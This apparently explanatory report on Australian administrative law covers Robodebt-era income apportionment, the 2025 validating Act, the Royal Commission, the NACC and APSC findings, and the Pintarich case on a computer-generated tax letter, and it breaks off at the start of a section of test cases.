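On 15 July 2025, all three judges of the Full Federal Court held that the AAT was wrong, because casual workers earn their wages on the days they work. DSS had been right to reject the AAT's reading, although it did so before a court had settled the point. Two judges held that the AAT's error made no difference, because counting the money when Chaplin received it also produced a debt of $806.16.

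Kennett J dissented. He thought the statute fixed a person's entitlement at a "single correct answer", which could not change with the evidence an official had. If officials could not tell when Chaplin had earned some of his pay, they could not be satisfied that that pay had caused an overpayment, so they could not include it in the debt.

The High Court unanimously rejected that view on 17 June 2026. The judges read the benefit formula as instructions to the person applying it, who has to act on what they can establish. They did not accept that Parliament meant officials to disregard income they knew someone had received. They therefore accepted DSS's method of counting such pay when the person received it.

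In the litigation, DSS defended a position that gave officials a lawful way to calculate old debts without splitting a payslip, and did not defend apportionment. After the Full Court ruling, it announced that it would restart its assessments on that basis (Department of Social Services, 2025). Six weeks after the ruling, the government announced a law that would make most recalculation unnecessary.

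### Making the past lawful

The government introduced its bill on 4 September 2025 and Parliament passed it on 26 November, while Chaplin's case was still unresolved. It became law on 4 December as the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, and the apportionment provisions took effect the next day.

The Act covers wages earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020. A past decision is not invalid "merely because" officials used apportionment, and the law now treats such decisions as always having been valid. A person can still dispute a debt on other grounds, such as a wrong wage figure.

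Officials making new decisions about old wages must first look for records showing the benefit fortnight in which the person earned the money. If there are none but they know the pay period, they apportion the pay. If they do not know the pay period either, they count the money when the person received it, which is the method that the High Court later found in the old law.

The Act preserves any claim that a person already had under the general law, which is the law that judges have developed. One example might be a claim to recover money paid in response to an unlawful demand. Parliament probably preserved these claims because an existing legal claim can count as property, which the Constitution lets the government acquire only on just terms. But few people would sue in the Federal Court over a $330 debt.

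Parliament also excluded the treatment of income under Robodebt. The Parliamentary Library thought it was unclear how the wording applied to people in the Robodebt programs who had sent in payslips. DHS had not averaged their tax data, but it had probably apportioned many of their payslips. This uncertainty could affect many of the class action members whose debts were based on their own records.

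### The payment scheme

Schedule 3 of the Act set up the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme for people with affected debts from the period between 20 September 2003 and 6 December 2020. The minister told Parliament that the government would repay debts under $200 in full. It would pay $200 for debts of $200 to $2,000, $400 for debts of up to $5,000, and $600 for larger debts.

This is fairly generous in a typical case. Someone with the median $330 debt would receive $200, slightly more than the average error in the sampled debts that were too high. People whose debts should have been larger can also claim. But someone with a single debt of $15,000 gets $600 however large the error was, while someone with five debts of $300 could get $1,000.

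Anyone who accepts a payment gives up all claims against the Commonwealth over apportionment, including the right to join a class action. They also cannot challenge decisions about the payment through ordinary internal or Tribunal review, so the minister has to provide a separate process in the scheme's rules. After the High Court's ruling, the secretary of DSS confirmed that the scheme was open to people with debts raised before 5 December 2025 (Lye, 2026).

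### Reasons and objections

The government argued that recalculating potentially millions of debts by hand would cost billions of dollars, take staff away from people who needed help, and leave former recipients uncertain for years. It considered apportionment a reasonable way to judge someone's need from a payslip, and said that most of the debts staff had recalculated without it had barely changed. Many people also no longer had the records needed for an exact calculation.

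These are good reasons not to reopen every file but weaker reasons to validate the debts, because the government could have repaid people or waived debts without declaring the calculation had always been lawful. The Parliamentary Library noted that the explanatory memorandum contained no justification for making the change retrospective, and that the government had not clearly explained why payments covered debts only from 2003 when the practice had begun at least 12 years earlier.

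Anglicare Australia, a network of church charities, said that validation "denies people the chance to have their cases properly considered". It also feared that people on low incomes would feel they had to accept a payment much smaller than their loss. The Australian Council of Social Service wanted higher payments and a waiver of the outstanding debts. The Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did nothing for people who had been wrongly prosecuted.

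The government attached a human rights statement to the bill, which acknowledged that validation limited people's entitlement to social security and argued that the limit was proportionate. A parliamentary human rights committee reported on the bill but had no power to stop it.

The government could also avoid the committee by amending the bill late. On 29 October 2025 it added a power to stop the benefits of people with outstanding arrest warrants for serious violent or sexual offences. The Point (2025) reported the Australian Council of Social Service's complaint that the committee had not assessed this late change.

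Retrospective validation has since become a regular tool. In November 2025, Parliament validated child care subsidy decisions going back to 2018 in which a departmental computer system had applied the wrong start dates. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* (2026) reports that another bill, introduced in February 2026, would validate unlawful child support decisions. Services Australia had knowingly not followed part of the child support law for six years because it thought the results would seem unfair. By November 2025, the agency had registered 144 possible or actual legal compliance issues across its programs.

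### Would a bill of rights have prevented Robodebt?

Supporters of the idea can point to a Dutch case from the same period. The SyRI system let government bodies pool personal data about residents, including their taxes, benefits and housing, and run it through a risk model to find people worth investigating for fraud. The government would not disclose the model and did not routinely tell people that the system had flagged them.

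On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance because nobody outside government could adequately check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

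Dutch courts cannot test an Act of Parliament against the Dutch constitution, but the constitution gives binding treaty rights priority over ordinary statutes, so courts can use the Convention much like a bill of rights. An Australian federal court could not have struck down an equivalent law for lacking transparency or proportionality. If the Australian Parliament had legislated for Robodebt in 2015, as DSS advised was necessary, a right like those in the Convention might have been the best ground for challenging the law.

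Robodebt had no such legislation behind it, and Deanna Amato did not need a constitutional right to win in 2019. The difficulty was getting a court to rule, because DHS could end a dispute by cancelling the debt. Dutch law let civil society organisations challenge SyRI's legislation in the public interest, so the state could not end the case by removing one person from a list. That advantage came from the Dutch rules on who may sue, and Australia could adopt similar rules without a bill of rights.

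The childcare benefits scandal shows that serious failures can happen even in a country that has the Convention. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded back their entire childcare benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Some lost their homes or fell deeply into debt. The authority also used a risk model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

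Parents could rely on the Convention in court throughout, yet the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh "all or nothing" approach to repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Journalists, members of parliament and a few persistent lawyers did more to expose the scandal than the Convention did.

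Australia's system worked better in one respect, because most Tribunal members who considered averaging rejected it. In the Netherlands, parents appealed to judges who could apply rights but accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. Both agencies dealt with people one by one, and most people could not see that others had the same problem. SyRI was easier to challenge because its legislation was public and organisations could contest the system as a whole.

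A bill of rights might have mattered more for apportionment, where Parliament changed the law to validate an unlawful calculation. Under the European Convention, a court could ask whether the public reason for doing this was strong enough and whether the burden on individuals was proportionate. The government might still win. In 1997, the European Court of Human Rights allowed Britain to cancel building societies' claims for refunds of tax they had paid under invalid regulations, although the Woolwich had already won its own refund.

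The building societies were trying to use a drafting mistake to keep money. Many welfare recipients have a stronger claim to protection, because they had reported their wages as instructed and then repaid money they did not owe. The government would answer that the typical error was small and that it was offering payments to people who could no longer prove a loss.

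## The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption findings

By 2021 the Tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Federal Court had dealt with Robodebt, but none had established how an unlawful scheme got through Cabinet. The Coalition governments that ran the scheme did not call a royal commission. Labor won the federal election of May 2022, and on 18 August the new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead a royal commission into the scheme.

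Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, she issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, and the Commonwealth produced more than 958,000 documents. She heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings, which were livestreamed.

In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff asked DSS informally for its legal advice, and DSS officials chose what to send. In the class action, neither side planned to call ministers or officials as witnesses. At the Royal Commission, Holmes could show people emails they had written, demand a public explanation, and then check the answer with someone from the other department. She also had the Cabinet papers, which freedom of information law normally keeps from the public. Even so, The Point reports that her commission found it "remarkably difficult to get any kind of consistent answer".

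### How the proposal reached Cabinet

On 12 February 2015, DHS sent Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, a minute asking for permission to develop four proposals, one of which became Robodebt. According to Holmes's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, DHS acknowledged in the minute that averaging was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income and would need new legislation. Morrison gave permission on 20 February.

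Less than five weeks later, the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that settles the budget, approved the scheme. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. The paper before the committee did not mention averaging or any legal obstacle. DHS had instead inserted a statement that the new approach would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. Holmes found the omissions "apt to mislead Cabinet".

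She recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs legislation, attach any legal advice on the point, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's law office, agrees with that advice. The government told the NACC in February 2026 that it had made these changes.

### Ministers and lawyers

Holmes thought Morrison should have asked why the legal problem he had read about in February had disappeared by March. Shorten, the minister responsible for Services Australia when the report came out, quoted her conclusion that Morrison had let Cabinet be misled because he failed to make "that obvious inquiry". Holmes also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when people did not respond.

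The Commissioner criticised three later ministers for how they defended the scheme. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, warned welfare recipients on television, "We will find you, we will track you down". The Goulburn Post reports that she found Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism. She said that Christian Porter, as Minister for Social Services, should at least have told his department to show him its legal advice. She found that Stuart Robert had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

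Holmes made her most serious finding about a lawyer against Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS. She concluded that in 2017 Musolino had dishonestly held back advice that averaging was unlawful, because senior executives did not want to hear it. Holmes also found that when a new secretary, Renée Leon, raised doubts about the scheme in 2018, Musolino overstated the arguments for it and cited a legal principle that she knew did not exist. The NACC later concluded that Musolino had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

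DSS also received unwelcome advice in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz gave it a draft opinion that the Social Security Act did not allow debts based on averaging. DSS never had the opinion finalised. While an opinion stays in draft, officials can treat its conclusion as provisional and carry on. Holmes recommended that DSS and Services Australia either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record their reasons for not doing so.

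In 2017 DHS hired the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme's operation. By the end of May, PwC had drafted a 106-page report that endorsed the scheme's overall intent but concluded that its implementation "requires a redesign". DHS paid the full fee of about $939,000, yet PwC never delivered the report. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of DHS, had told PwC not to provide it, so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The NACC demanded records from both organisations and found no written explanation of why PwC had not delivered it.

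### Fifty-six recommendations or fifty-seven

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described its list as 57 recommendations but numbered only 56. These range from better telephone access for welfare advocates to a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The unnumbered one is to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. Hamilton (2023), writing for the Parliamentary Library, counts 57 but notes that Commissioner Holmes did not present it as a formal recommendation.

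The government rejected the unnumbered proposal, which would have reduced its own secrecy. Because it calls that proposal a closing observation, it can still say that it accepted every recommendation, 49 in full and seven in principle by The Canberra Times's count. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), ministers argued that Cabinet works only if its members can speak frankly in private.

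Under Holmes's proposal, officials could still have withheld a Cabinet document if they could identify a public interest reason for doing so. In *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution?*, O'Donovan (2023) considers this proposal and a companion recommendation on keeping records of important decisions the keys to reforming the public service. The misleading paper of March 2015 was a Cabinet document, so it would have been exempt from release under section 34 if a journalist had asked for it in 2017.

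### The public service inquiry

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a separate chapter and recommended that it stay sealed, to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the referrals went to the federal police, the NACC, a legal professional body, department heads and the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials.

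The Australian Public Service Commission reported first. Holmes had referred only current employees to it, because only they could face a penalty. The Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) records that department heads and the Minister for the Public Service added former staff and former agency heads, bringing the total to 16 people. Some of the former heads objected that the law did not clearly allow an inquiry into people who had left. Holmes had recommended clarifying the law in July 2023, but Parliament did not amend it until August 2024, when the inquiries were nearly finished.

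In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 of the 16 had breached the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. A single failure can breach several parts of the code. Campbell's 12 breaches came from six failures, including not making sure in 2017 that DHS obtained legal advice about the scheme. Leon's 13 breaches came from four failures, including telling the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain".

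The inquiry recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four people still in the public service, one of whom retired before the penalty could take effect. The former officials could not be penalised, but for five years they must disclose the finding if asked when they seek federal government work. The Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, named only Campbell and Leon. He argued that the public needed to know about failures at the top. Naming the others, he said, could lead to job losses out of proportion to what they had done, and might make officials less cooperative in the several hundred conduct investigations held each year.

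Pearls and Irritations' *The APSC's Robodebt code of conduct inquiry* (2024) called the result "too little, too late and not convincing". The anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the penalties were fair, but an employment inquiry can deal with carelessness and silence, which were far more common in Robodebt than provable lies.

### The NACC declines to investigate

The NACC had been open for less than a week when it received Holmes's six referrals. The Commissioner, Paul Brereton, knew one of the six people well. He declared the conflict and delegated the decision on whether to investigate to a deputy, Nicole Rose.

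In October 2023 Brereton attended a panel meeting about the referrals. Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* reconstructs the meeting from draft minutes and notes. Brereton told the panel that the royal commission had been thorough and that a second inquiry was unlikely to expose more misconduct. He pointed out that the NACC could not provide a remedy, whereas the public service inquiry could. He also thought it would be against the public interest for the NACC to reach different conclusions on the facts. He left while the panel decided, then returned and told its members that the decision might be controversial but was right.

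Rose formally decided on 16 April 2024 to take no action, and the NACC announced this on 6 June. Hundreds of people complained. Gail Furness, the Inspector of the NACC, handles complaints about the agency. She hired Robertson, a former Federal Court judge, to examine how the agency had managed the conflict of interest.

Furness found in October 2024 that Brereton had engaged in "officer misconduct". Under the NACC Act, the term includes conduct that arises from a mistake of law or fact, which is what she found. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS 2024) welcomed her conclusion that apprehended bias had affected the decision not to investigate. Apprehended bias means that a fair-minded observer might have doubted the decision's impartiality, whether or not anyone was biased. Furness did not decide whether the NACC should have investigated, but she recommended that someone else reconsider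 the question.

Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision not to investigate. On 10 February 2025 he decided that an investigation was in the public interest, because the alleged conduct could amount to crimes such as dishonestly influencing a public official. He also thought that if the evidence was too weak, it might be in the public interest to publish that result. This was a good answer to Brereton's worry about conflicting findings, because Holmes had made grave findings against six people, and any of them who had not acted corruptly had an interest in a public statement to that effect.

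Lawyers Weekly reported that the NACC drafted a media release disclosing Nettle's view that the referrals raised a corruption issue, then published a version that omitted his view.

### What the NACC counts as corruption

Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner who had taken no part in the first decision, began the investigation on 4 April 2025, with Nettle as her chief adviser. They questioned the six people and 33 other witnesses in private. Their report, published on 11 March 2026, contains findings of serious corrupt conduct against two people and clears four:

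| Person | Holmes's finding | NACC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Deliberately misled Cabinet's budget committee | Corrupt conduct: misled DSS, but not shown to have meant to mislead the committee |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS senior official | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Withheld legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | Not corrupt |
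| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Involved in misleading the committee; stopped legal advice and the PwC report | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed the committee to be misled; may have known or avoided asking | Not corrupt |

Section 8 of the NACC Act defines corrupt conduct in four ways, and Kilgour relied on two of them. One covers conduct that could adversely affect the honest or impartial performance of an official's duties. The other covers a breach of public trust, which usually means using official power for an improper purpose. The NACC had never made a finding under either definition before.

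In 2023 the NACC's own lawyers had advised that there was some doubt about whether the definition covered the referred public servants' conduct. On its own, the wording about honest performance seems to describe one person corrupting another, such as a businessman who bribes an inspector. Kilgour held that it also applied to an official who is dishonest in doing their own job, because section 8(3) extends the wording to an official's own conduct and she thought it unlikely that Parliament had meant to leave out such dishonesty.

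Neither definition requires the official to have gained anything, but the conduct must affect the honesty or impartiality of official work. In *Independent Commission Against Corruption v Cunneen* (2015), the High Court read similar words in a New South Wales statute as excluding conduct that merely makes official work less effective. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of "serious maladministration" but said that such maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

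### Mark Withnell

Withnell's division at DHS developed the scheme. By late February 2015, DSS would accept it only if DHS did not change the way it calculated income. On 27 February, Withnell told two DSS officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had a subordinate reword the proposal so that the plan looked different, although its substance was the same.

His accounts of this did not match. He told the royal commission that DHS had abandoned averaging, but told the NACC that he had expected officers to average income only as a last resort, after a full manual investigation. His lawyers then submitted that there was too little evidence to establish what he had said at the meeting.

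Kilgour tested the second account against the figures. DHS had the staff to investigate only about a tenth of the planned cases manually, and the projected savings of $1.2 billion depended on automatic averaging for people who did not reply. If Withnell had believed that officers would investigate each case first, DHS had sent Cabinet a plan without a worked-out process or valid costings. Withnell conceded that this would have been "a gross deception". Kilgour rejected his account and concluded that Withnell had always intended to use averaging.

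Kilgour was less sure that Withnell had meant to deceive Cabinet. Two of his subordinates believed DHS's argument that the method was only the old last-resort averaging and so needed no legislation, and she considered it reasonably possible that they had persuaded him by 26 February. Withnell said he had always thought the method unlawful without legislation, but she doubted this because nothing in his emails or his colleagues' evidence supported it. Her doubt about this admission, which was against his own interest, helped to clear him of the charge that Holmes had upheld.

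Kilgour thought the most likely explanation for the lie was exhaustion. Witnesses described Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above Withnell, as a bully whom few people dared to contradict. Kilgour inferred that Golightly had probably demanded that Withnell solve the problem with DSS, but that Withnell had devised the deception himself. Golightly has since died and could not give her side.

### Why Morrison was cleared

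The main question in Morrison's case was whether a minister who has read that a plan needs legislation must ask questions when the next version does not mention it. Kilgour thought it unlikely that he had noticed the inconsistency. The budget committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members relied on summaries from the Department of Finance and assurances from departmental secretaries. Kilgour accepted Morrison's evidence that he had not asked officials to avoid legislation, which the officials who testified confirmed.

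Holmes and Kilgour were partly answering different questions, since a minister can fail in his responsibility to Cabinet without being dishonest. But they also disagreed about the March paper. Holmes held that Morrison was not entitled to rely on it without further question, while Kilgour did not accept that he should have realised it was misleading. The workload explains how a committee member could miss the omission, but it is a weaker excuse for Morrison, who had approved the February minute and whose own portfolio was putting the proposal forward.

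Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that the NACC had vindicated him and that the scheme's implementation began after he left the portfolio. The manual version in fact started in July 2015, two months before he left.

### No prosecutions

As in Wilson's case, prosecutors could not have used what Withnell told the NACC against him at a trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that this protection, called use immunity, normally accompanies the power to make people answer questions even when the answers incriminate them.

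The case against Withnell depended heavily on what he had told the NACC, including that he had drafted the misleading changes himself. The NACC considered his evidence to the royal commission admissible in a criminal trial. But Kilgour thought that without his later admissions to the NACC and the contradictions they exposed, a jury could reasonably doubt how far he was involved and what he knew. She therefore did not refer him to the Director of Public Prosecutions, so prosecutors did not assess whether the documents and the DSS witnesses would be enough.

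### Criticism of the NACC

The Greens called the result a "slap on the wrist" and said the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free". The Monash Lens article argues that ministers can avoid responsibility simply by saying that nobody advised them. Kilgour's reasoning about Morrison does little to discourage this, though it would be wrong to call a minister corrupt for that purpose.

Other critics objected to the private hearings. The NACC can hold a public hearing only if exceptional circumstances justify one and it is in the public interest. Kilgour decided that a referral from a royal commission was not an exceptional circumstance, and that public hearings could prejudice a trial or unfairly damage reputations. The risk to a trial was a sound reason for privacy while charges were still possible. The concern about reputation is less persuasive for the six people whom Holmes had already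 questioned before a livestream audience that eventually reached 686,161.

Kilgour replied in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that the published report sets out the referrals, the relevant evidence and the basis for each finding. The Australia Institute, a think tank, wants Parliament to let the NACC hold public hearings whenever they are in the public interest and to widen the Inspector's powers.

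The government had planned to publish the sealed chapter in November 2024, but delayed it when the Inspector called for a new decision. It released the chapter the day after the NACC's report. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account to Centrelink in 2017, told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### What a royal commission depends on

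Only a government can call a royal commission, and few governments want one into their own conduct. Holmes began work almost three years after averaging ended, so she could only explain the scheme. The timing also made it easier for those she criticised to dismiss her findings as political. Morrison attributed the case against him to a "false political narrative" promoted by Labor. Labor did have a political interest in the inquiry, but the emails and Cabinet papers are still genuine.

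After Holmes reported, the government chose which recommendations to adopt, and each body that received a referral applied its own test. Neither the public service inquiry nor the NACC upheld her three findings against Campbell, although the public service inquiry found other serious failures. Holmes warned in her preface that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

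The documents Holmes obtained have held up better than some of her conclusions about individuals. They gave class members grounds to reopen their settlement. When the NACC used its powers in 2025 to demand records from DSS and Services Australia, most of what it received duplicated material Holmes had already collected.

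## A tax letter that was held not to be a decision

The NACC's findings depended on what individual officials had known and intended. In May 2018, while Robodebt was still running, the Full Federal Court decided a tax case in which an official's state of mind determined whether the government had made a decision at all.

The tax office had told a man in a letter that it would accept a certain sum as the "payout figure" for his debt. He borrowed the money and paid it. The tax office later claimed more interest, and two of the three judges ruled in its favour.

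### The letter

Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. The tax office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72 in November 2014, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). About $821,000 of this was tax and about $335,000 was interest, which tax law calls the general interest charge. His accountant asked the tax office to remit, or cancel, all the interest.

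The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to act in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. He and Pintarich discussed it by telephone early in December but understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that the tax office required the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February 2015, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so that he could take them to his bank.

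Celantano recorded a lump sum of $821,762.75, the tax alone, in the tax office's processing system and keyed information into one of its hundreds of template letters. A computer generated the letter, and the tax office sent it from another location without him seeing it. According to Woellner (2020), in *It is a bad look*, limitations in the tax office's system prevented him from proofreading the final version.

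The letter was dated 8 December 2014 and carried a Deputy Commissioner's name. In it, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Celantano told the court that the sentence about interest should not have been there and that he could not explain how it got in.

Pintarich's bank lent him the money on the strength of the letter, and he paid on 30 January. Over 18 months, the tax office gave him a series of inconsistent messages:

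| Date | What the tax office told Pintarich |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2014 | He owed $1,156,787.72 |
| 8 December 2014 | It would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January |
| 11 December 2014 | He owed $1,166,902.00 |
| 15 May 2015 | It would not cancel most of the interest, and he still owed $344,604.90 |
| 18 August 2015 | It had sent the December letter in error, and he owed $361,222.47 |
| 13 May 2016 | It would cancel part of the interest, partly because of the misleading letter |

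In 2016 the tax office argued that its routine account statements should have alerted Pintarich that he still owed the interest. He had received three of them before he paid. But the letter promised to accept the lower figure only if he paid by 30 January, so he could reasonably have expected the statements to show the full balance until then.

### What Pintarich had to prove

Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on a late payment if satisfied, for example, that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable to do so. A much broader ground is that cancelling the interest is "otherwise appropriate".

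Pintarich applied under the ADJR Act to set aside the May 2016 decision, although it was partly in his favour. He argued that the tax office had already used section 8AAG in December 2014 to cancel nearly all the interest, and could not use the power again to reach a less generous result. Both sides accepted that if the tax office had made such a decision in 2014, it had no power to make the 2016 one.

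Pintarich's case was unusual because he wanted to hold the government to a decision it denied having made. Nobody disputed that he could challenge the 2016 decision, so a court would hear him either way, and the meaning of "decision" determined whether he won.

Pintarich lost before a single judge, Tracey J, in the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). Tracey J treated the letter as possible evidence of a decision, but not as the decision itself, and found that nobody had considered the request to cancel the interest by the time the letter went out. Celantano wrongly believed that he could cancel no more than $75,000, when his authority had no limit, so he would hardly have thought he was cancelling over $300,000.

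Tracey J also thought the payout figure was more naturally read as the tax plus the interest that would build up between the letter and the payment date. The amounts support this reading, since the figure exceeded the tax by $17,352.68 and the interest from 8 December to 30 January would be about $16,600 at the rate of $2,198.15 that the tax office charged Pintarich for one week in January. Pintarich, who did not have Celantano's notes, could not have been expected to work this out from a letter that called the total a payout figure.

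### The majority's argument

On appeal, Moshinsky and Derrington JJ reasoned as follows:

1. The natural reading of the letter was that $839,115.43 would discharge all the tax and interest in the November statement.
2. The tax office could cancel interest under section 8AAG only by making a decision to do so.
3. Such a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion".
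4. Neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion on the request by 8 December 2014.
5. The tax office had therefore made no decision to cancel the interest, whatever the letter conveyed.

All three appeal judges accepted Pintarich's reading of the letter and rejected Tracey J's. They pointed out that the letter's heading referred to his "Income Tax Account", the name on the November statement, which covered both tax and interest. Pintarich did not contest Tracey J's findings about what Celantano had thought, and both sides agreed that cancelling the interest required a decision. The dispute was therefore about the third step, the mental-process test.

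Celantano had reached some conclusions, including that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay tax that was already due. The majority treated this payment arrangement and the cancellation of interest as separate matters, each requiring its own conclusion. The tax office could therefore rely on the part of the letter that Celantano had intended and disregard the rest.

The majority acknowledged that people might think it unfair for the tax office to go back on its letter, and that the result might make people less able to rely on official letters. They did not think either point could make the letter a decision.

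### Where the test came from

The majority took the mental-process test from *Semunigus v The Minister for Immigration & Multicultural Affairs* (1999), a Federal Court of Australia refugee case about timing. Getachew Semunigus, an Ethiopian man, was seeking a protection visa. On 12 June 1998, a member of the Refugee Review Tribunal signed a decision against him and handed it to the registry staff. At 4.39 that afternoon, his adviser sent the tribunal more material. The staff did not send out the decision until 18 June.

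Once a tribunal has made its final decision, it has generally used up its power and cannot reconsider. Lawyers call such a tribunal *functus officio*. Finn J had to determine when the decision became final. He held, "for present purposes", that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then giving it finality by an outward act. On that basis, the tribunal had made its decision on 12 June. He also warned that attempting an exhaustive definition was not useful, because the answer could depend on the context.

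In the Federal Court of Australia's *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration & Multicultural Affairs* (2000), nobody disputed that the tribunal member had made up his mind, but the parties disagreed about which outward act had made his conclusion final. Finn J's formula did not settle this very clearly. All three appeal judges adopted it, but two of them thought the member could still have recalled his decision when the new material arrived. The appeal nevertheless failed.

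The majority in *Pintarich* recognised this difference but saw no reason not to apply Finn J's general statement to cancelling interest. They had some support, since later judgments had approved the statement and the idea was older. In *Evans v Friemann* (1981), Fox ACJ had described the making of a decision by a person as "a mental process".

### Kerr J's dissent

Kerr J accepted that Celantano had not meant to cancel the interest, but thought the tax office had still decided to cancel it. He agreed that Finn J had fairly described what decisions usually involve. But Finn J had been answering a different question, and Kerr J did not think Finn J's description could serve as a test for whether a decision existed.

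He cited *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome*, a 2015 case in Western Australia. Two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach at the same time. The shire approved one application, and the court held that this also refused the other, although nobody had separately considered refusing it. The organisation that missed out could therefore seek review.

The majority distinguished *Polo* because approving one tournament necessarily ruled out the other, whereas Celantano could agree to a payment date without cancelling any interest. They also noted that *Polo* concerned whether a review body could hear a case. These differences are real, but *Polo* still shows that an official can make a decision without consciously reaching the conclusion it contains.

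Kerr J's strongest objection was that it would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law" if an official could renounce an apparent decision because it did not match their thinking. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, receives a faulty typed version and signs it without checking. The comparison also shows that the majority's reasoning is not limited to computers, since a typist's mistake could equally produce a letter stating a conclusion the official had never reached.

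He also drew a comparison with judges, whose orders remain decisions even when they do not express what the judge meant. The comparison is less persuasive because courts have a formal procedure for correcting such slips. The tax office had no equivalent for Pintarich's letter, and told him eight months later that it had been a mistake.

Kerr J replaced the mental-process test by asking whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. He also considered it important that Celantano had authority to cancel the interest and that nothing had alerted Pintarich to the error. He wrote that a tax demand from a dog catcher would not count as a decision, because nobody could think it had legal effect. He also noted that the bank had relied on the letter, so the majority's approach might harm people outside the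 dispute.

Kerr J observed that several departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only if someone asked for a review. He concluded that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" and must allow for decisions that computers make without human thought.

The tax office could have made a narrower argument, conceding that the letter was a decision but arguing that it was invalid because nobody had considered the conditions in section 8AAG. Officials can sometimes treat a decision made with a serious legal error as having no legal effect, and then decide again. The tax office chose not to argue this, so Kerr J could not rule on the point. The argument might have protected public revenue without requiring the court to find that there was no decision at all.

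### The limits of the ruling

The computer in *Pintarich* put together a letter from information that Celantano had entered. It did not assess Pintarich's request or choose a result, and Celantano was responsible for the request throughout. The court therefore did not have to consider a program that reaches its own result without any official, although lawyers often discuss the case as one about automated decisions.

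The majority framed their test as a requirement for cancelling interest under section 8AAG, and accepted that Finn J's statement "may not be applicable in relation to all issues". They also said that cases about which decisions people can challenge under the ADJR Act were of little or no help. They were not interpreting the word "decision" in that Act or replacing the test in *Bond*.

They thought such cases were "unlikely to arise very often", and that the government would usually need evidence, rather than just its own word, to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. Kerr J doubted that these disputes would be rare, because officials now worked so closely with automated systems.

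The court also left open two other ways someone might hold an agency to what it has said. At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter and his payment had formed a contract. They also raised estoppel, a principle that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on to their detriment. Pintarich applied to add both arguments.

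All three judges refused, because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised the arguments at the trial. For example, it might have disputed that borrowing the money had left him worse off. Kerr J thought the arguments were "not without potential merit". Someone who receives a similar letter could still raise them at trial.

The Tax Institute, a professional body for tax advisers, reported that on 17 October 2018 the High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal because his case had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal does not make the Full Court's reasoning a High Court precedent.

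### Three test cases

Some statutes avoid the problem with a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The following examples assume no such provision applies.

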